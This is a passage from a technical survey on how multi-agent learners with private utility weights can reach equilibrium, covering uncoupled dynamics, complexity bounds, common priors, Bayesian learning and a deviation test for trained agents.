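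For utilities of long-run averages, *Convex Markov Games* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists in games where every agent sees the state. Each agent's utility must be a continuous, concave function of its own occupancy measure, which records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) allows the utility to depend continuously on the other agents' policies too. With those policies fixed, an agent's average reward vector is a linear function of its occupancy measure, so any continuous, concave utility of average rewards qualifies. A weighted sum is continuous and concave, so agents with weight vectors meet this condition whatever their weights are.

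## Whether agents can learn an equilibrium knowing only their own utility

Agents with private weight vectors have an equilibrium under mild conditions, but the theorems that prove this do not show how to find it. If each agent adjusts its policy using only its own utility, the group may circle the equilibrium or move away from it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that every learning rule in a broad class has this problem in at least one game. Their theorem gives much stronger support than Li and colleagues' own proof to the claim that agents must see or model each other's utilities.

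### Uncoupled learning

Let xᵢ be the strategy of player i, uᵢ its utility function, and ẋᵢ the rate at which its strategy changes. A learning rule is uncoupled if

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x contains the current strategies of all the players. Player i may observe what everyone is doing and may use its whole utility function, but its rule may not depend on anyone else's utility function. Hart and Mas-Colell consider this a natural restriction because it is much easier to observe what others do than why they do it.

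Learning would be easy in a game with a single equilibrium x̄ if the players knew everyone's utility function. They could calculate x̄ and follow the rule ẋ = x̄ − x, which takes them straight there from any starting point. Players who know only their own utility function cannot use this rule because they cannot calculate x̄.

Economists already knew that particular uncoupled rules, such as moving towards a best reply, fail to reach an equilibrium in some games. The 2003 theorem doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so it also applies to uncoupled rules that are less selfish or less sensible.

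### Three players who each want to mismatch the next

In the paper's main example, three players stand in a circle and each chooses A or B. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ, a number close to 1, if it plays A and the next player plays B, 1 if it plays B and the next player plays A, and 0 if they choose the same.

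Let xᵢ now be the probability that player i plays A. Player i expects aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) from A and xᵢ₊₁ from B. In the only equilibrium all three players randomise, so each must be indifferent between its actions, which gives

xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ / (1 + aᵢ).

Each player's equilibrium probability therefore depends on the previous player's payoff rather than its own. If a₃ rose from 1 to 1.5, player 1 would have to play A 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, but player 1 doesn't know a₃.

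Suppose some uncoupled rule always converged to the equilibrium.

1. When every aᵢ is 1, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).
2. Change only player 3's payoff, to a₃ = y/(1 − y) for some y near 1/2. The equilibrium becomes (y, 1/2, 1/2), and the rule must keep all the players still there.
3. Player 1 has the same utility function in both games. An uncoupled rule must therefore also keep player 1 still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game.
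4. So in the original game, if player 1 drifts away from 1/2 while the others stay there, nothing makes it turn back. The same holds for players 2 and 3.

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian measures how a small change in xⱼ affects the speed of player i. By step 4, the diagonal entries are all zero, so their sum, the trace, is zero. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so the real parts of the eigenvalues sum to zero. These real parts are the rates at which small deviations from equilibrium grow (if positive) or shrink (if negative). Except in the borderline case where they are all zero, at least one is positive, so some small deviations grow and move the players away from equilibrium.

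Under gradient learning with every aᵢ equal to 1, player i follows the slope of its own payoff, so ẋᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ₊₁. The system's eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. Players who all start with the same probability move to 1/2 together, but any difference between them grows about 38-fold with each full turn around the equilibrium, until they reach probabilities of 0 or 1.

This argument works even if the players are only slightly uncertain about each other, such as when each aᵢ could lie anywhere between 0.999 and 1.001. The problem can also arise with only two players and no randomised strategies. In the paper's other example, each player chooses a point on a disc, and the only equilibrium is a pair of definite points.

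### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers rules that depend smoothly on the players' current strategies, with no randomness and no memory of earlier play. To meet its standard, a rule must converge from every starting point in every game of a family, fast enough that small deviations shrink exponentially. A rule that fails this standard may still reach equilibrium in a particular game. Hart and Mas-Colell list classes of games in which uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. They point out that belonging to such a class gives a player information about the others, since in a zero-sum game, for instance, a player's own utility function determines its opponent's.

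An ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so no rule of this kind can work in every Bayesian game either. With many types per player, however, agents that share a prior and know how utilities depend on types already know every player's expected utility in Harsanyi's lottery game. Each could in principle calculate an equilibrium, so its learning would not have to be uncoupled.

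Hidden variation in utilities can also make learning more stable. Suppose each player in the mismatch game gets a private bonus for playing A, drawn uniformly between −s and s, and every aᵢ is 1. Player i should play A if its bonus is at least 2xᵢ₊₁ − 1. Averaged over its types, its best reply near the equilibrium is to play A with probability

1/2 − (xᵢ₊₁ − 1/2)/s.

If every player gradually moves towards its best reply, the largest real part of any eigenvalue is −1 + 1/(2s), so the players converge to the equilibrium if s is above 1/2 and circle away from it if s is below 1/2. The proof above no longer applies because a player's equilibrium behaviour now depends on its own utility, so the player doesn't have to stand still when its behaviour drifts. Small private differences are not enough for convergence because A's advantage over B already ranges from −1 to 1 without the bonus.

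### Random search with memory

Players can also avoid the theorem by randomising and remembering past play. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) proved that two periods of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) with probability one whenever such an equilibrium exists. A player repeats its action if every player chose the same action in the last period as in the one before, and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. One period of memory is not enough in general, according to the survey of earlier results in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026).

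Regret testing, which Foster and Young (2006) introduced, requires even less information. A player doesn't observe the other player's actions and need not know that there is another player.

1. The player picks a randomised strategy and uses it for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying an action at random.
2. At the end of the block, it compares its average payoff with the average from each action it tried.
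3. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, it picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise it usually keeps the old one.

With suitable settings, the rule brings play arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour in any finite two-player game. Germano and Lugosi modified it so that players' strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability one in general finite games.

These results show that agents can reach equilibrium without information about each other's utilities, but the methods are slow. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, describe the known uncoupled rules that converge as exhaustive searches, in which a player that is doing badly switches to a random action rather than a better one. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. If only one is an equilibrium, the two-period rule needs roughly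 a million rounds to play it twice in a row.

Private types make the search larger because players have to search over policies. A vehicle with ten possible weights and two roads has 1,024 deterministic policies, so two such vehicles have more than a million combinations of policies.

### Rules that anticipate payoffs

Memory can help without random search. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players that keep additional variables as they learn. In one version, a player tracks the payoff pᵢ that each of its actions would currently earn, along with a smoothed record zᵢ of past values:

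żᵢ = λ(pᵢ − zᵢ).

The player then responds to pᵢ + γλ(pᵢ − zᵢ) instead of pᵢ. The second term estimates the trend, so the sum is a forecast of the payoffs γ units of time ahead. The player still uses only its own payoffs.

This is enough to stabilise the mismatch game. If gradient learners forecast half a unit of time ahead and λ is large, the eigenvalues change from 1 ± 1.73i to approximately −1 ± 1.73i. The players then spiral inwards because each responds early enough to its neighbour's drift.

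The forecast has to suit the game. If one multiplies all the payoffs by k and keeps the same forecast, the players converge only for k between about 1/2 and 2. With smaller payoffs the forecast is too weak to stop the outward spiral, and with larger ones the players overreact to the trend. Toonsi and Shamma prove that every higher-order gradient rule fails in some rescaled version of the mismatch game. They also prove that, if the payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions, then for any isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability, some higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. That rule still works if the utilities change slightly.

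*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extends the positive result to almost all finite games and to players that observe only the payoffs they actually receive. It also constructs pairs of games with different patterns of interaction in which no rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one can be stable at that of the other. Each such equilibrium can therefore be learned by some rule, but no single rule works for all of them. A designer who knows roughly what all the agents want can choose a suitable rule, while an agent that knows only its own utility cannot reliably tell which rule the game requires.

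Some equilibria can also be learned only with rules that are undesirable for an agent to use. A game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same action has two pure equilibria and a mixed one between them. A higher-order gradient rule can converge to the mixed equilibrium only if the rule's additional variables are unstable by themselves. The 2026 paper links the stability of these variables to whether a player facing fixed payoffs eventually learns its best action.

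### Which mixed equilibria self-interested learners reach

For several families of simple learning rules, the equilibria that attract all nearby play are exactly the strict ones, in which each player would lose by switching to any other action. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies a weaker property called uniform stability, in which players who start close to a mixed equilibrium stay close under a broad range of rules.

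If a mixed equilibrium and its surroundings are uniformly stable, players can converge to it by taking small steps towards slightly randomised best replies. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Such an equilibrium must also be strategically Pareto optimal, at least against small changes. This means that no small joint change of strategies makes every player better off than it would be if it alone had kept its equilibrium strategy.

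The two vehicles with visible weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on speed have a mixed equilibrium that fails this test. Suppose vehicle 1 raises its probability of taking the fast road by 0.1 and vehicle 2 lowers its own by 0.1. Given the other's new probability, vehicle 1 gains 0.008 from having changed its own, and vehicle 2 gains 0.006. Each therefore has a reason to keep adjusting its probability the same way as before, and they end up at one of the pure equilibria.

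A strategically Pareto optimal equilibrium can still be unstable. In the mismatch game, a player gains in this sense only if its probability and the next player's probability change in opposite directions. Three players in a circle cannot all do this at once, so the equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal. It still repels gradient learners.

### Obstacles unrelated to privacy

Some learning problems would remain even if every player knew every utility function. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) discusses a 2023 theorem by Milionis and others about a game with two players and three actions each. No continuous learning rule, coupled or uncoupled, can keep every equilibrium of this game fixed and also steadily move all other play towards the set of equilibria. However, the game depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. In games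 without them, a rule that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium always works, but the players must compute that equilibrium first.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of a rule that always converges, in every game, then a fast algorithm for finding equilibria would also exist. The conjecture does not limit the number of steps, and the paper gives reasons why it may be hard to prove.

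Neural networks pose a further problem, because an agent's utility is generally not a concave function of its network's parameters. Training therefore usually aims for a point where no agent can gain by a small change, known as a first-order or local Nash equilibrium. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which each of two players chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The game's first-order equilibria form a closed loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic rule can keep all of these points fixed and reliably draw every starting point towards them, for much the same reason that nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it while holding the rim still. Adding a finite memory that returns to the same resting state doesn't help. The result doesn't cover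 methods that converge to one selected equilibrium, which is all a trainer needs, or methods that use randomness or sudden jumps.

### How much the agents have to communicate

An uncoupled learner can learn about the other players' utilities only from their behaviour. A player with two actions reveals at most one bit per round, so the number of bits the players must exchange to find an equilibrium puts a lower bound on the number of rounds they need.

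Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that the minimum number of rounds an uncoupled rule needs to reach an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. For some positive constants ε and c, any such rule needs at least 2^(cn) rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium in some games with n players and two actions each. The bound also covers randomised rules, and it still holds if a small fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily. For two players with N actions each, the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of N.

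These bounds apply even to players with unlimited computing power, so they don't depend on P differing from NP or on any other assumption that a computation is hard. Checking a proposed equilibrium, by contrast, takes very little communication, since each player only has to report whether it could gain by deviating. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to find, because the communication required grows only polynomially with the number of players, which is consistent with the success of no-regret learning.

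The exponential bound depends on utility functions being almost arbitrary, so it is a serious obstacle for agents that know nothing about each other's rewards, but not for agents whose weight vectors are the only private information. With 30 players and two actions each, one player's utility function is a table of more than a billion payoffs. A weight vector contains far less information. If 100 agents know each other's reward functions and lack only the weights on three objectives, they can send all the weights in 9,600 bits, at 32 bits per weight, and then each run the same algorithm to compute the same equilibrium. If they also share a prior over the weights, they can compute a Bayesian Nash equilibrium without sending anything.

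### How hard the equilibrium is to compute

An agent with all the necessary information still has to compute the equilibrium. This problem belongs to the class PPAD, in which a solution always exists but the known general methods may have to follow an exponentially long path to reach it. Researchers widely believe that the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

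The results for ordinary games are discouraging. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant error, finding an approximate equilibrium between two players with N actions each takes roughly N^(log N) time. This result assumes that following a path to its end in an exponentially large graph takes nearly exponential time. That assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT, which, as Fortnow reported, AI systems refuted in October 2026. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, explain that the new 3-SAT algorithms save too little time to contradict Rubinstein's assumption. Under the same assumption, they prove that the problem stays hard even when a much larger error is allowed. With payoffs of 0 or 1 and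 a large enough fixed number of players, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find strategies from which no player could gain more than 0.99 by deviating.

Allowing some agents to be dissatisfied doesn't remove the difficulty either. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier result about games where each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, approximately satisfying almost all the players is still PPAD-hard in some of these games. An OpenAI preprint released in October 2026 presents a proof of the conjecture.

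Types make the problem larger because, in Selten's reading, every type is a separate player. A game between two vehicles with 1,000 possible weights each therefore has 2,000 players. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014), also by Rubinstein, shows that approximating a Bayesian Nash equilibrium within some constant error is PPAD-hard even with two players and a fixed number of actions.

Finding an approximate equilibrium can be tractable if larger errors are allowed. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type and expected payoffs between 0 and 1. In the policies it finds, no type can gain more than 0.191 by deviating. The algorithm also works with more players if their payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions.

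The algorithm starts with every type undecided. If a type prefers one action whatever the undecided types do, within the range of probabilities that the algorithm allows, it is decided and plays that action with probability 0.809. This may settle further types. Types still undecided at the end play both actions with equal probability. If decided types play their preferred action with probability 1 − p and the other with probability p, a decided type can gain at most p by deviating, and an undecided one at most (1 − 2p)/(4(1 − p)). These limits are equal when p is about 0.191, which gives the probability of 0.809 above. For the version with many players, the problem is PPAD-hard at errors below about 0.088 even when each player has a single type, so its difficulty at errors between 0.088 and 0.191 remains unresolved.

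Equilibria without randomisation can be even harder to find. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) that deciding whether a Bayesian game has such an equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two players. According to *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011), finding an approximate one is NP-hard even if an exact one exists. That proof uses correlated types. If all pairs of types are equally likely, a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists, so independent private weights are easier here too.

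These results concern the worst case. Equilibria are also hard to compute in some auctions, such as simultaneous second-price auctions where bidders want bundles of items, but NPGA and SODA found accurate equilibria in many others. Pieroth and colleagues treat the complexity of computing equilibria as a separate question from whether learning algorithms converge in practice.

### Information in training and in execution

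Hart and Mas-Colell contrast their theorem with an earlier result by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, which shows that players are in equilibrium if each knows its own utility function and the others' strategies and responds optimally. An uncoupled learner has the same information, but Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that this information does not guarantee that players will converge to an equilibrium.

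This distinction resolves much of the disagreement between the first two views. A type-conditioned policy at equilibrium needs only its own agent's type and observation as inputs, as the shared-prior view holds. Finding that policy may require information about everyone's utilities, and the 2003 theorem supports this part of Li and colleagues' claim. A central trainer can have that information because the simulator draws the utilities. It may compute an equilibrium directly or choose a learning rule that is stable for that game, then give each agent a policy that runs on local information. The theorem and the communication bound don't apply to this trainer, but the computational limits do.

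Access to the utilities doesn't help unless the trainer uses them to change the direction in which the agents learn. In AA-MAMORL, the critic receives every agent's weights, but each actor still moves in the direction that raises its own agent's utility. If the critic were perfectly accurate, this direction would depend only on the agent's own utility, the current policies and the distribution of weights. AA-MAMORL would then be ordinary gradient learning with better estimates, and would still move away from equilibrium in the mismatch game. The bidders in NPGA also learn by increasing their own payoffs, so NPGA's success must come from the structure of the auctions rather than from information about rivals' utilities.

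If competing firms refuse to reveal their agents' utilities even for training, then without a shared prior or a known class of games, the agents are fully uncoupled. They can still find an equilibrium by random search, but in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

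## Where the prior comes from and what happens when it is wrong

Agents with a shared prior can skip this search, but someone has to supply the prior, and every Bayesian Nash equilibrium depends on it. For example, the rule of bidding half one's valuation depends on valuations being uniformly distributed.

A designer who trains agents in a simulator chooses the prior by choosing how to draw the agents' utilities. A designer who knows nothing about the system's future users may draw weight vectors uniformly, but this is as much an assumption as any other. The trained network doesn't store the distribution anywhere, so if the distribution is wrong, the designer usually has to train the policies again.

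### The two roads with the wrong prior

The threshold of 0.618 in the two-road game is an equilibrium for uniform weights. Suppose the other vehicle belongs to a courier firm that is usually in a hurry, so that its weight on speed is below x with probability x³ instead of x. It still follows the policy it learned in training and takes the fast road if its weight is at least 0.618. With uniform weights it would do so on 38 per cent of trips, but now it does so with probability

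p = 1 − 0.618³ ≈ 0.764.

The best threshold against it is 1/(2 − p), or about 0.809. A vehicle that keeps the old threshold takes the wrong road whenever its own weight is between 0.618 and 0.809. At a weight of 0.618, the fast road is worth 0.146 to the vehicle and the safe road 0.382.

If the vehicle's own weights are still uniform, its average payoff is 0.500 with the old threshold and 0.523 with the new one, so its mistake lowers its payoff by about 4 per cent. The average loss here is 0.618δ², where δ is the error in the threshold. Small errors in the prior therefore cause only small losses on average, though the losses are not small for types near the threshold.

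The loss is larger if both vehicles belong to courier firms and keep the threshold of 0.618, which gives each an average of 0.278. A vehicle that switched to 0.809 alone would get 0.309. If both retrained with the correct distribution, they would reach a threshold of 0.724, the solution of t(1 + t³) = 1, and each would get 0.380. Neither vehicle can recover much of the loss alone, because most of it comes from both policies being out of date. A test that drew weights from the training distribution would not detect the problem, because the old policies are still in equilibrium for that distribution.

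### Arguments for and against a common prior

A common prior ends Harsanyi's regress of expectations, since each vehicle then knows what distribution the other assumes for its weights. Agents that train together in one simulator automatically share a prior, since all their policies adapt to the same draws. Agents that have seen the same long record of types should also reach similar estimates of the distribution.

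The assumption of a common prior is harder to defend when firms train their agents separately. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, object that players often start with different information and judgements, and that perhaps none of them knows the true distribution. They also cite earlier economists who questioned whether common priors are plausible or necessary.

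Agents with different priors can still have an equilibrium, but they have to know one another's priors to calculate it, which is almost as demanding as sharing one. Tao and Xu assume this knowledge to avoid a further hierarchy of beliefs.

Agents can also share a prior that is wrong, and this doesn't always harm them. Suppose the vehicles' weights are uniformly distributed, but both vehicles trained with the courier distribution and use the threshold of 0.724. Each then gets an average utility of 0.634, more than the 0.618 at the equilibrium for the uniform distribution, because they crowd the fast road less often. They are not in equilibrium, since either could gain 0.018 if it alone lowered its threshold to 0.580. A high global utility therefore doesn't show that the designer chose the right prior.

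### Learning the distribution from revealed types

Tao and Xu study players who estimate the distribution while they play. The players know the distribution's family, but not the value of some parameter, such as the mean.

1. Each player starts with its own belief about the parameter.
2. In each round, chance draws new types. Each player sees its own type, and they play an equilibrium that fits their current beliefs.
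3. At the end of the round, everyone learns all the types and updates by Bayes' rule.

The players may be averse to two kinds of risk. The first comes from not knowing their rivals' types in the current round, and it remains however much data they collect. The second comes from not knowing the distribution of types, which they gradually learn. In one of the paper's two models, players assess these risks separately, and in the other they merge them into a single prediction of their rivals' types.

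The two models differ even for risk-neutral players, because a player in the merged model treats its own type as evidence about the distribution of types. For example, a firm with low costs this month infers that costs are probably low in general and expects its rival to charge less. In the other model, the firm doesn't use this information until the next round. The merged model is the ordinary Bayesian calculation and needs less simulation.

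Tao and Xu prove that both models have an equilibrium if, among other conditions, each player's loss is strongly convex in its own action. The equilibrium is unique if each player's own action affects its marginal loss more than all its rivals' actions combined. Risk aversion makes this condition stricter because it can amplify the effect of the rivals' actions.

They also bound the error after a finite number of rounds. Under standard conditions on the family of distributions, the strategies in a late enough round t differ from the equilibrium for the true distribution by at most

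C / √(t − 1)

with probability at least 1 − ε, where C depends on ε. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

In their simulation, two firms set prices between 1 and 3. Each firm's cost has a true mean of 1, but one firm initially believes the mean is about 0.65 and the other believes it is about 1.35. The largest error in the firms' prices was typically about 0.02 after one round and 0.0008 after 500. The error was small from the start partly because a firm's best price changes by only a third as much as the price it expects from its rival.

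This approach is limited because it requires everyone to reveal their types after each round. Firms may publish their past costs, but agents with private utilities need never disclose their weights. A vehicle can instead estimate how often the other one takes the fast road. After 100 trips against the courier, the typical error in this estimate would be about 0.04, which would shift the threshold by 0.03 and reduce the vehicle's average utility by about 0.0005 per trip. But this works only if the courier's policy doesn't change during those trips.

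### Insuring against unlucky types

An agent can also prepare for unfavourable types instead of learning how common they are. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to maximise their conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is their average utility over a chosen worst fraction of the possible combinations of types.

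The agents in this work have a correct common prior, so the method isn't designed for an unknown one. But maximising CVaR is the same as maximising an expectation under a distorted prior that makes bad outcomes more likely, which can protect an agent if the real prior is worse than expected. Suppose a vehicle knows its own weight and considers only the worst half of its encounters with uniform weights. The fast road is occupied on 38 of every 100 trips, and all of these are among the worst 50, so the vehicle acts as if the road were occupied 76 per cent of the time. It uses a threshold of 0.809, which happens to be the best reply to the courier. If the other vehicle's weights really are uniform, this caution lowers its average utility by 0.030 per trip.

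The experiments provide little evidence for the method. Eriksson and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly generated games and report that one risk-sensitive algorithm had an average utility of −4.2 but an average of 23.7 over the worst quarter of outcomes. By their own definition this is impossible, since the average of the worst quarter can't be higher than the overall average. The algorithm also changes each agent's policy to benefit both agents, so it pursues global utility rather than an equilibrium. The paper leaves the study of Bayesian Nash equilibria to future work.

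### Learning from prices without a prior

Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, analyse one game both with and without a common prior. Several agents buy or sell a resource, such as shares or cloud computing time, over a number of periods. If Dₜ is total net demand in period t, the price is

pₜ = qₜ + βDₜ, where qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + αDₜ.

The coefficient α measures the lasting effect of demand on the price, and β measures the temporary effect. An agent's type determines its constraints, such as how much it has to buy, and may give it information about the market.

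With a common prior, this game has exactly one Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. An agent that buys more raises the price it pays, so its utility is strictly concave in its own purchases and it always has a single best reply. A standard algorithm can compute the equilibrium efficiently. The equilibrium can be arbitrarily inefficient if some agents buy while others sell, but Hossain and colleagues bound the inefficiency when every agent must buy a fixed amount.

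Without a prior, the agents play many rounds with newly drawn types. After each round, an agent sees the prices and receives estimates of α and β, from which it can reconstruct total demand:

Dₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + βDₜ₋₁) / (α + β).

For example, suppose α = β = 1 and the price goes from 10 to 14 to 15. Demand was 4/2 = 2 in the first period and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 in the second. An agent that bought 0.5 each time can deduce that the others bought 1.5 and then 1. It doesn't learn who bought how much, or why, but these totals are enough to work out how a change in its own purchases would have affected its costs. It then adjusts its strategy slightly in the better direction.

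Hossain and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, their final strategies are an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is stronger than the guarantee of no-regret learning, which is that average play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. For continuous types, however, part of the error bound shrinks only as 1/log R, where R is the number of rounds, so halving that part requires squaring R, for instance from a thousand to a million. Errors in α and β add another term, which does not disappear unless the estimates improve. In a simulation based on exchange-rate data, with two agents and three types each, the strategies converged towards the exact equilibrium over 500 rounds.

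The proof relies on a property called strong monotonicity, which ensures that simultaneous gradient steps move the strategies towards the equilibrium. The mismatch game from Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem lacks this property. The equilibrium still depends on the distribution of types, so if the distribution changes, the agents have to learn again.

### Beliefs about strategies

Agents can also hold beliefs about what others will do without holding any about what others want. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players in an infinitely repeated game who know only their own payoffs. Each player starts with a probability distribution over its opponents' strategies for the whole game, plays a best reply to that distribution, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players choose, the players learn to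 predict one another, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A 1991 two-player version of the paper states the condition more simply. Kalai and Lehrer require each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

Even a very small probability is enough. A theorem that Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, include in their survey shows why. If an agent initially gives the truth probability w, its squared prediction errors over the whole future have an expected total of at most

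ln(1/w).

For w = 0.01, this is 4.6. If the opponent has two actions, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average there can be at most 230 rounds with an error that large, however long the game lasts. If w is one in a hundred million, the limit is only about 920 rounds.

If a player predicts its opponent accurately and chooses a best reply to its prediction, its strategy is close to a best reply to the opponent's real strategy. Its predictions about actions that nobody takes may remain wrong, but play still comes to resemble play in some Nash equilibrium.

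By a corollary of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players with hidden payoffs who are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the repeated game eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the real game, as if they had known each other's payoffs from the start. A prior therefore matters less the longer the same agents interact, though it may affect which equilibrium they reach. The corollary requires fixed utilities, so it doesn't apply when utility weights are redrawn every episode. The theorem doesn't contradict the results on uncoupled learning, because a player whose beliefs contain a grain of truth already has some information about the others.

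### Why the grain of truth is hard to guarantee

Beliefs that look reasonable can easily exclude the truth. Suppose two vehicles each put a fixed weight of 0.7 on speed and believe that the other takes the fast road with a fixed but unknown frequency, which both initially estimate at 1/2. The fast road is then worth 0.35 and the safe road 0.30, so both take the fast road and get nothing. Each raises its estimate to 2/3, which reduces the value of the fast road to 0.23, so both take the safe road. Their estimates return to 1/2, and both take the fast road again.

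The vehicles always make the same choice, because they have the same weight, beliefs and experience. In the long run each takes the fast road on four trips in seven and never finds it empty. Its average utility is 0.13, when it could have had 0.30 by always taking the safe road. Neither vehicle ever discovers the pattern, because its prior rules out that the other reacts to past trips, even though any vehicle that learns from past trips reacts to them.

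Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, each player's best reply is a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy conditions of learnability, consistency and diversity together. Expanding the set of strategies that the beliefs cover doesn't necessarily help, because the best reply may lie outside the larger set too.

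Foster and Young's 2001 reply applies directly to private utilities. They considered games like matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to avoid a match, and added to each payoff a small private amount drawn from a continuous distribution. At equilibrium both players would have to randomise almost evenly. But a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions, which almost never happens when payoffs are drawn this way. The players therefore act deterministically, and if they could predict each other, one would want to change its action. Foster and Young concluded that rational players in such games cannot all learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use.

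This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's corollary. If there are finitely many possible payoffs, a correct prior gives the actual payoffs positive probability. If payoffs are continuous, any particular payoff has probability zero, and the strategy that goes with it may too. Continuous weight vectors raise the same difficulty.

Nachbar's results leave learning possible in some games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy an opponent might use. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in a class of games that includes coordination games.

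### Reflective oracles

The same problem affects AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones higher probability. AIXI itself isn't computable. Ng and colleagues explain that its prior therefore excludes any environment containing another AIXI agent, so two such agents cannot have a grain of truth about each other.

Jan Leike and colleagues solved this problem in 2016 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. Such a program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about its own output and then producing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases, so that the program produces each output half the time.

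Agents with access to the oracle can consider all programs that use it, including other agents of the same kind. They choose policies by Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. This work extends Kalai and Lehrer's result from repeated games to general reinforcement learning and shows that a very broad set of beliefs can contain a grain of truth. However, the oracle is not computable either, so no one can build such an agent exactly.

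### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents form beliefs about their own future actions as well as about everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. One reason to expect such similarities, according to the paper, is that AI agents can be built from the same base model.

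If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, an agent considering a deviation assumes that the others will keep their policies.

If the two vehicles with a weight of 0.7 from the earlier example run identical software and know it, each predicts that the other will choose the same road as it does. The fast road is then worth 0 and the safe road 0.30, so both take the safe road. Each gets more than the 0.13 it got when it believed the other had a fixed frequency. But while one vehicle is on the safe road, the other could get 0.70 by switching to the fast road, a deviation gain of 0.40. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can therefore settle on policies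 that are not a Nash equilibrium, even though their predictions are correct.

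## How to tell whether trained agents are in equilibrium

The two vehicles that run identical software settle on the safe road, although either could more than double its utility by switching to the fast one. Their learning curves would not show this, because neither vehicle tries the fast road any more. Checking whether trained agents are in equilibrium therefore requires testing whether any agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

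### The deviation test

The test follows directly from the definition of the deviation gain.

1. Stop the training and freeze every agent's policy.
2. Choose one agent and one of its types.
3. Draw the other agents' types from the prior, given the chosen type, and train a new policy for the chosen agent against the frozen policies.
4. Compare the utilities of the new policy and the old one over fresh episodes.
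5. Repeat for other types and other agents.

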